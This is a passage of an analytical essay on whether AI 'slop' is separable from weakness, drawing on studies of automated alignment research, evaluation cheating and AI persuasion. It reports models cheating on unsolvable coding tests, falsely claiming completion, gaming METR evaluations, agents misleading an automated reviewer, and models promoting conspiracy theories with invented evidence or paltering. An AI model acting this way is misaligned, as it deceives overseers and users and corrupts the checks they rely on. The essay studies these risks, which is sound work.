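His answer on self-improvement depends on how fast feedback arrives. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ways to speed up training and 100 ways to make a superintelligence safe, and 90 of each don't work. Developers can try out the speed-ups and keep the ten that help. They can't try out the safety measures, so they pick the one with the best arguments. If the arguments for the measures that fail are just as good as the others, developers have a 90 percent chance of picking one that fails. The same error rate therefore stops progress on safety but not on training speed. Demski adds that developers can also train the AI on tasks with quick results, so it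 would probably become less sloppy at those tasks.

He distinguishes short-term from long-term effects, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing making AI powerful from making it safe. A change to training can help this month and cause problems in two years, and then the quick test is misleading too.

I think this reply answers the charge of inconsistency, and Byrnes largely accepts its premises. He expects that people will be able to build a superintelligence before they can build an aligned one, partly because the first task allows trial and error. But he doesn't think slop is what makes this dangerous. The assistants might fail by producing convincing nonsense, by answering "I don't know", or by being misaligned themselves, and he thinks it doesn't matter which, since somebody will build a superintelligence anyway. People also fool themselves without AI's help. Byrnes gives the example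 of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who he thinks already wrongly believes that he has solved the alignment problem.

### What an honest "I don't know" is worth

Demski conceded that his position depends on the answer to Byrnes's question. He thinks it would be much better for an early AI to answer "I don't know" than to produce convincing slop. But he agrees that if the leading laboratories wouldn't care whether their own AI considered it safe to proceed, giving them almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

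Suppose ten developers are each about to rely on a flawed safety measure. If the AI argues well for the measure, all ten go ahead. If it admits that it has no solution, perhaps four stop and six go ahead. If Byrnes is right about developers, all ten go ahead either way. A further difficulty for Demski is that six reckless developers may be nearly as bad as ten if one unsafe superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe. The four who stop would help mainly by gaining time or by persuading the others.

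*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops the false-solution scenario more fully. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. In one kind of failure, the researchers find no solution and know it. In another, their research contains errors that nobody detects, and they are confident that they have succeeded. Byrnes dismissed this distinction, but it matters to anyone who would act differently in the two cases.

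They expect such errors because much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and even experts make systematic errors on some of them. For example, a team may have to decide what a weaker model's honesty on a test implies about a stronger model's honesty in use. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but training an AI on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and an AI's mistakes may not resemble the ones reviewers are used to. For instance, when testing a model for scheming, an AI might give the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

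Errors can also enter when people combine studies that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without running an experiment, and they don't estimate how likely any of this is.

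They do cite figures on what models do when a correct answer is impossible, which is the purest case of the conflict Demski has in mind. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These results support his claim about training, though the models also often behaved honestly.

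### Whether less slop means more power

Byrnes's most practical objection is that reducing slop is the same work as making AI more powerful. He thinks the main obstacle to building a dangerous superintelligence is getting AI to form coherent and correct understandings of complex subjects, which is more or less what Demski wants to do. On this view, a discovery that brings useful safety research forward by a day also brings the danger forward by a day. Safety researchers could get less sloppy AI just by waiting six months, but that wouldn't help anyone. Another participant in the discussion had hoped such work would bring safety research forward by perhaps three days for each day it brought the danger forward.

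Byrnes also argues that getting models to extrapolate better early gains nothing. A superintelligence would have to be good at extrapolating, so models must improve at it at some point on the way. He sees no reason why the time from that improvement to superintelligence would be longer if the improvement came tomorrow rather than in 20 years. It would be longer if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, were also holding developers back, but he thinks they already have more than enough computing power.

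Demski agrees that less sloppy AI would probably speed up progress overall. He compares making AI less sloppy to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who might run off a cliff. The shoes make him faster, but they also improve his reactions and even his wisdom. The choice depends on whether one cares more about his reaching adulthood or about how long he stays a teenager. The analogy assumes that AI labs will race ahead whatever safety researchers do. If the labs might slow down, Byrnes's advice to wait looks better.

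### Accuracy and convincingness as separate scales

The claim that slop and weakness are the same thing is easier to judge if accuracy and convincingness are separate scales.

| | Convincing | Not convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A correct proof that readers can follow | A correct answer with a poor explanation |
| Inaccurate | A flawed safety plan with good arguments | A flawed plan that experts reject at once |

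Neither Demski nor Byrnes drew this table, so their positions on it are inferred. Both would expect the accurate and convincing cell to last wherever people can check results. Demski also thinks the inaccurate but convincing cell is stable where feedback is slow, because training keeps rewarding such outputs. Byrnes considers the whole bottom row, where outputs are inaccurate, to be weak AI. He thinks models leave that row as they become powerful, and that how convincing they are before then makes little difference to the eventual outcome. Neither discusses accurate but unconvincing answers, but that cell is probably not stable, because developers have an obvious reason to improve the explanations.

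An honest "I don't know" doesn't fit in the table because it makes no claim that could be wrong. Two equally weak models may therefore produce very different amounts of slop because one declines to answer more often, as GPT-5-mini did compared with o4-mini. This is a reason not to treat "sloppy" and "weak" as synonyms. Byrnes could reply that knowing when to decline is itself an ability. That is true, but "weak" would then mean more than being unable to solve the problem.

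One model can also belong in different cells on different tasks, which is all Demski's claim about the cliff requires. The important question is therefore how abruptly performance changes between tasks people can check and tasks they can't.

### Where checking is easy and where it is not

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. A colleague of Demski's predicted that an upcoming model would make mistakes too subtle for him to find. Demski answered that he could ask for a machine-checkable version and count the model as having failed if it couldn't provide one. Such checks can catch wrong answers in mathematics, however persuasive models become. A similar approach works for some research. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, a language model proposes algorithms and a program automatically scores each one. Its developers reported improvements on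 mathematical and computing tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that no program can score. They gave an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

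The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small tests, and never started over when the results were poor. This is good support for Demski's cliff, since the same agents were excellent at one part of a project and poor at another.

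It is less helpful to Byrnes's claim about convincingness. The reviewers found the papers dense and heavily hedged, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more compelling conclusion. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. That looks much more like the AI Byrnes describes as not working very well.

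However, the reviewers were unusually hard to fool because they had spent months on the same questions. A more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". In safety research, such a conclusion could do harm because people easily take "we looked and found nothing" as reassurance.

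Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some members of the team are also known, as they point out, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

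### When the check itself fails

An automatic check helps only if passing it requires doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, and the estimate varied greatly depending on how METR counted those attempts.

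| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The result is a reason for caution about the claim in Demski's argument that models do well where people can test them. Models sometimes pass a test by cheating instead of doing the task, and a developer who didn't notice the cheating here would have overestimated the model more than twentyfold. METR did notice it, so the case shows how people could overrate a model, but not that anyone did. Whether more persuasive models could hide such cheating is a separate question.

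### Automated safety research

The strongest evidence against the gloomy view comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten faults in other models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and confident answers that hide uncertainty. Several of these are close to what people mean by slop.

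For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. This mean is zero if an agent makes no improvement on one of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single weak test. The researchers also kept one test hidden and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

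The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations. But the methods did not always eliminate a fault. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted.

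These results are most relevant to Byrnes's claim that reducing slop is the same work as making AI more powerful. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and most methods trained the small model on its own outputs. So it seems developers can make a model less sycophantic, or more open about its uncertainty, without first making it much more intelligent. This only partly answers Byrnes, because the check on general abilities tested for losses, not gains. Correcting ten known faults is also much less than giving a model a coherent understanding of the world, which is what he considers dangerous.

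Another trial came closer to Demski's scenario, because the AI doing the safety work was slightly weaker than the one it was trying to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. The result is encouraging for the claim that AI can help align its successors. But a team would also see a good score if the audit missed something, and Chen and colleagues say such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

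They chose faults that existing tests can measure, and they expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. So their study shows that some safety research lies on the near side of the cliff, but it doesn't contradict the claim about the cliff. The agents also occasionally behaved somewhat as Demski would predict. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent just reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step.

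### Whether errors become more random

If a better model's remaining mistakes were random, people could catch many of them by asking again. Suppose a model picks at random among the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question. Two attempts will give different answers two thirds of the time, which shows the user that at least one is wrong. If the model always picks the same wrong option, asking again won't reveal the mistake.

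Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. It ranges from 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake to 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely random.

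Random error made up a larger share of total error on questions where models reasoned for longer, and in longer attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The commercial models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025.

The random share of a model's error can rise while both kinds of error fall. For example, if a small model has 20 units of random error and 20 of consistent error, and a large one has 7 and 3, the random share rises from 50 to 70 percent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to mixing up the technical definition of "incoherence" with its ordinary meaning. The technical measure is also quite different from Demski's coherence. A model that gave the same false answer every time and never admitted doubt would score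 a perfect 0 on the measure but lack at least two of his four properties.

The finding is mildly reassuring about the false-solution scenario. It suggests that on very hard questions a larger model's wrong answers would often differ between attempts, so a team that asked several times might get safety plans that contradict each other. Averaging several answers also helps, and in a test with o4-mini the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But a team that asks only once and likes the argument gets neither benefit.

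The reassurance is weakest when training aims at the wrong target, which is also where Demski's argument is strongest. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and believe that the models' training had aimed at roughly the right target. They worry that with a wrong target, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. A model trained to sound right to its raters would be an example, and asking it the same question ten times might produce the same convincing mistake each time.

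## Whether persuasion could hide the decline

A safety team that gets the same convincing mistake every time it asks has no reason to suspect anything. For worsening decisions to go unnoticed across a whole society, something similar would have to happen on a much larger scale. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. People can't tell from their own experience that they are doing worse.
2. Results from outside the AI arrive late, are hard to interpret, or never arrive.
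3. AI also misleads the people who check, such as auditors, reviewers and journalists.

A company might deliberately hide a decline by using a persuasive assistant to talk customers out of complaints, and a misaligned AI might do so by reassuring the people who oversee it. But a decline can also go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, because wrong answers can feel right. Someone who gets a wrong answer about pension rules, and feels surer for having asked, won't look any further. This takes no more than ordinary persuasiveness. The strong claim, that AI could hide a decline even from people with good evidence, requires superhuman persuasion.

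### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

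The human persuaders included the top tenth of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. To give the debaters an advantage, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
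| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. In a separate estimate, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement of one point could easily be due to chance.

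Limiting the AI's speed and reply length worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

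AI is more persuasive than the best debaters in the same chat window, but only matches them when both write at the same speed and length. Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on which comparison one uses. The first matters more in practice, because real assistants aren't slowed down to human speed.

The AI's advantage extended from opinions to donations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

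The most worrying result for concealment is that people seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. So the first condition seems to hold, at least within a single conversation. But most of these conversations were about policy, where a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

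### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

A developer who makes a model more persuasive may unintentionally make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

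About 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive lowered this share. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In open models, choosing the replies that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

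The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that the false claims appear because a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, developers might be able to improve accuracy without losing persuasiveness. The models are all from May 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

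### Whether the truth has an advantage

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive AI would on balance correct people's mistakes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it.

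Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the standard version of GPT-4o argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A version with its safeguards removed gave much the same result. On average, then, the true position was not clearly more persuasive than the false one, although large changes of mind (40 points or more) were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

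When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent when it argued for a theory. Belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its usual effect while using mostly true statements. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and it is hard to catch because a fact-checker who goes through the claims one by one finds little to correct.

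The researchers then tried four newer models with their normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

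GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, so a capable model can resist such instructions. The other three models would have been quite useful to someone trying to mislead people. Of those three, Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims, which is another reason not to judge how misleading an argument is by counting its falsehoods.

These models misled people because researchers told them to, so the experiment shows how AI could persuade people if someone wanted to hide the decline, not what assistants ordinarily do. It also shows that such persuasion can be reversed. After the conversations that had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the unguarded model, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its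 original level. In ordinary life, people would get such a correction only if somebody already knew that something was wrong.

### An adviser that is never right

People who use an assistant regularly might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

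In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. In the fourth, participants were usually confident but right only half the time. The AI was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

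Each figure below is the share of people whom the adviser persuaded in the fifth discussion.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
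| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. Still, among people who got no feedback and whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 48 percent gave up a correct answer because of the adviser, though they had been about 95 percent sure of that answer on average.

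Feedback didn't protect people completely. In the first experiment, participants had just watched the adviser fail four times, yet it still changed the minds of 61 percent of them on a question they were unsure about, compared with the roughly 40 percent the researchers estimated would have switched by chance. These participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they said they didn't trust. They thought it was about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

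Feedback can even make a rare error more harmful. In the third experiment, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67 percent of people out of a correct answer if they had seen that record confirmed, and 38 percent if they hadn't. The experiment wasn't designed around this comparison, so the result deserves less weight than the others. But it makes sense, because people who learn that an adviser is reliable have good reason to follow it, including the rare time it is wrong. Ground-truth feedback is therefore a better remedy for an assistant that is often wrong than for one that is wrong one time in a hundred.

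The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, which most studies of advice don't do. Over all five discussions, people agreed with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent. The AI had this lead from the first discussion, before it had a track record. Trust in AI seems to start high and fall only when people see it fail.

### When being right helps people resist

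Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers persuaded people 81 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 71 percent of the time when they argued against it. These figures cover only discussions in which the adviser's record couldn't explain the difference. Almost all of the gap came from people who were already sure of their answer. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident and about 17 for people who were 90 percent confident.

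The reason is that people who were right became harder to persuade as they grew more confident. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the adviser's predicted success fell from 82 to 60 percent. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83 to 77 percent. Presumably many of those who were confidently right knew something about the subject that helped them find the flaw in the argument. The advantage also appeared only in conversation, where a person can ask questions that expose a bad argument. When the AI just stated an answer, people were no better at rejecting false ones.

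This protects people less than it seems to, because they mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Truth itself may not have made the difference, because the true answer is usually the one the model would have given anyway.

Without feedback, people sometimes resisted a false claim and then trusted the same adviser just as much the next time. They were apparently sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If that happens outside the laboratory, people could catch quite a few of an assistant's errors and still trust it as much as before.

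The percentages may not predict what would happen in everyday use. The participants earned nothing for being right, most were students at one university, and five short chats in one sitting differ greatly from months of use. The adviser was also trying to persuade them. An assistant that is honestly mistaken might argue less skilfully, or it might be more convincing because its manner shows no sign that anything is wrong.

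### Misjudging one's own work

People can misjudge whether AI helps them even on work they know very well. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 of their own tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). But *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the programmers thought AI had sped them up.

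A second trial, which began in August 2025, no longer found a slowdown. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because programmers kept out the tasks where AI was most likely to help. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

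The first trial is decent evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, even when they could check with a clock. It isn't evidence that AI slows programmers down today. It also measured time, not mistakes, which are usually harder to see. Asking people isn't a good substitute for measuring their work. In its May survey of AI users, METR (2026) lists people's difficulty with complex quantitative questions as the most severe weakness of surveys.

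People may also like answers that serve them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand over value judgments or personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked Claude dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. In another, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

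Even the most common kind of severe case, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with paid raters.

This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, since the tool rated what a conversation could lead to and mostly couldn't observe what the person did next. Some people may have given a thumbs-up because they got exactly the help they wanted. There were a few signs of actual harm, though. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written, because "it wasn't me".

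### How many decisions it takes to see a decline

Even someone who learns the outcome of every decision may not notice a modest decline, because mistakes vary by chance from month to month. Suppose a person's error rate rises from p to q. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, one needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

decisions from before the change and as many from after it. If errors rise from 5 to 6 percent, n is about 8,100. A doctor who makes 2,000 diagnoses a year would need about four years of records on each side, and would have to know for certain which diagnoses had been wrong. If errors double from 5 to 10 percent, about 430 decisions are enough, or less than three months.

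An organisation is much better placed to detect a decline than a single clinician. Penda's clinics, with 400,000 visits a year, see 8,100 patients in about a week. A decline that no clinician could feel might be obvious in the records of the whole network, if somebody established which decisions were wrong and compared the two periods. Clinicians would miss such a decline without any persuasion, and persuading them would not hide it from a competent statistician.

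### What persuasion can't change

The most obvious objection to large-scale concealment is that bridges fall, patients die and accounts fail to balance whatever people believe. If an assistant wrongly convinces an engineer that a beam is strong enough, the beam can still fail. People would notice if their country's bridges collapsed ten times as often, so there is a limit to how large a hidden decline could become in any field where failures are visible.

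However, people might not work out why the structures collapsed. They could blame age, the weather or cheap materials, and some of these explanations would be partly true. If the investigators used the same assistant as the engineers, they might make the same mistake about the beam. So it would be much easier to hide that bad AI advice was the cause than to hide that something was wrong.

Rival AI systems and auditors also make the decline harder to hide. Costello and colleagues found large differences between models, so a person misled by one could have got an accurate answer from GPT-5.2. Companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's errors. A second model helps less when both make the same mistake, as they often do, and it doesn't help at all if nobody thinks to ask it.

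Auditors are harder to fool if they test things instead of relying on arguments. An accountant who counts the cash in the safe doesn't need to judge the manager's explanation of the figures, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by looking at what it had done. An auditor who reads a long AI-written justification and decides whether it sounds right is much easier to fool. In the experiments, people judged the accuracy of fluent arguments very badly.

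A third difficulty for the strong claim is that the effect of a short conversation isn't evidence of lasting control. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and its effect on new donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In their 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Talking to an assistant every day might renew the effect before it wears off, but nobody has tested this.

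The conditions also favoured the AI. People had agreed to take part for pay, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes in the first of the 2026 experiments. Many people would not otherwise spend that long arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. People who pick up false beliefs may also not spread them far. Conversations that promoted conspiracy theories barely increased people's stated willingness to post in favour of them, while conversations that argued against the theories had a large effect in the other direction. The posts were only mock posts, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI could mislead a few people who then mislead the rest.

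Persuasion could hide a society-wide decline in decision-making only if it worked on many subjects at once, lasted for years, and held up against visible failures and rivals who gain by pointing them out. None of these experiments comes close to showing that it can. They do show that people often can't tell good advice from bad when they don't see the results, and little more than that is needed for a decline to go unnoticed without anyone meaning to hide it.

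### Where a decline could stay hidden

How long a decline can last unnoticed depends mostly on how quickly results arrive and how clearly they point to the decision.

| Feedback | Examples | Could a decline stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and clear | Running a program, following directions to a shop | Hardly at all |
| Slow but clear | Designing a bridge, setting aside money for a known future bill | For years, until failures accumulate |
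| Fast but hard to interpret | Treating a cough, choosing whom to invite for interview | From individuals, but not from an organisation with good records |
| Slow and hard to interpret | Choosing a career or a diet, reforming schools | Quite possibly for decades |
| None | Judging a friend's motives or a disputed event in history | Possibly for good |

A cough usually goes away whatever the doctor prescribes, so recovery is weak evidence that the treatment worked. A career that goes badly might have gone worse with different advice, but the person has no way to find out. Jones and colleagues suspect that the prompt, unambiguous feedback in their experiments is rare in real life, and that it may be least common where over-reliance is most worrying.

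A field can also belong in different rows depending on the question. Programming gives fast feedback on whether code runs, but a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Safety measures for AI systems that don't exist yet, such as the unworkable plan in Wentworth's scenario, are an extreme case. Few people check them, and those who do have mostly arguments to go on and may use AI to assess those arguments, so all three conditions for concealment could plausibly hold at once.

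### Creating feedback where there is none

Organisations can measure errors without waiting for outcomes. They can mix questions with known answers into ordinary work and count how many people get them wrong. They can also have experts thoroughly examine a random sample of decisions without seeing what the AI recommended. If about 5 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of roughly 1,800 is enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. For a network the size of Penda's, that is fewer than one visit in 200 each year. Expert review works only if the experts can agree on what a mistake is, and Penda's reviewers agreed only modestly.

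A count of current errors can't show whether AI caused them unless there are also decisions made without AI to compare them with. METR's second trial shows how hard such decisions can be to get. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A hospital or a law firm could meet the same reluctance, so it would do well to record how its staff perform without AI while they are still willing and able to work that way.
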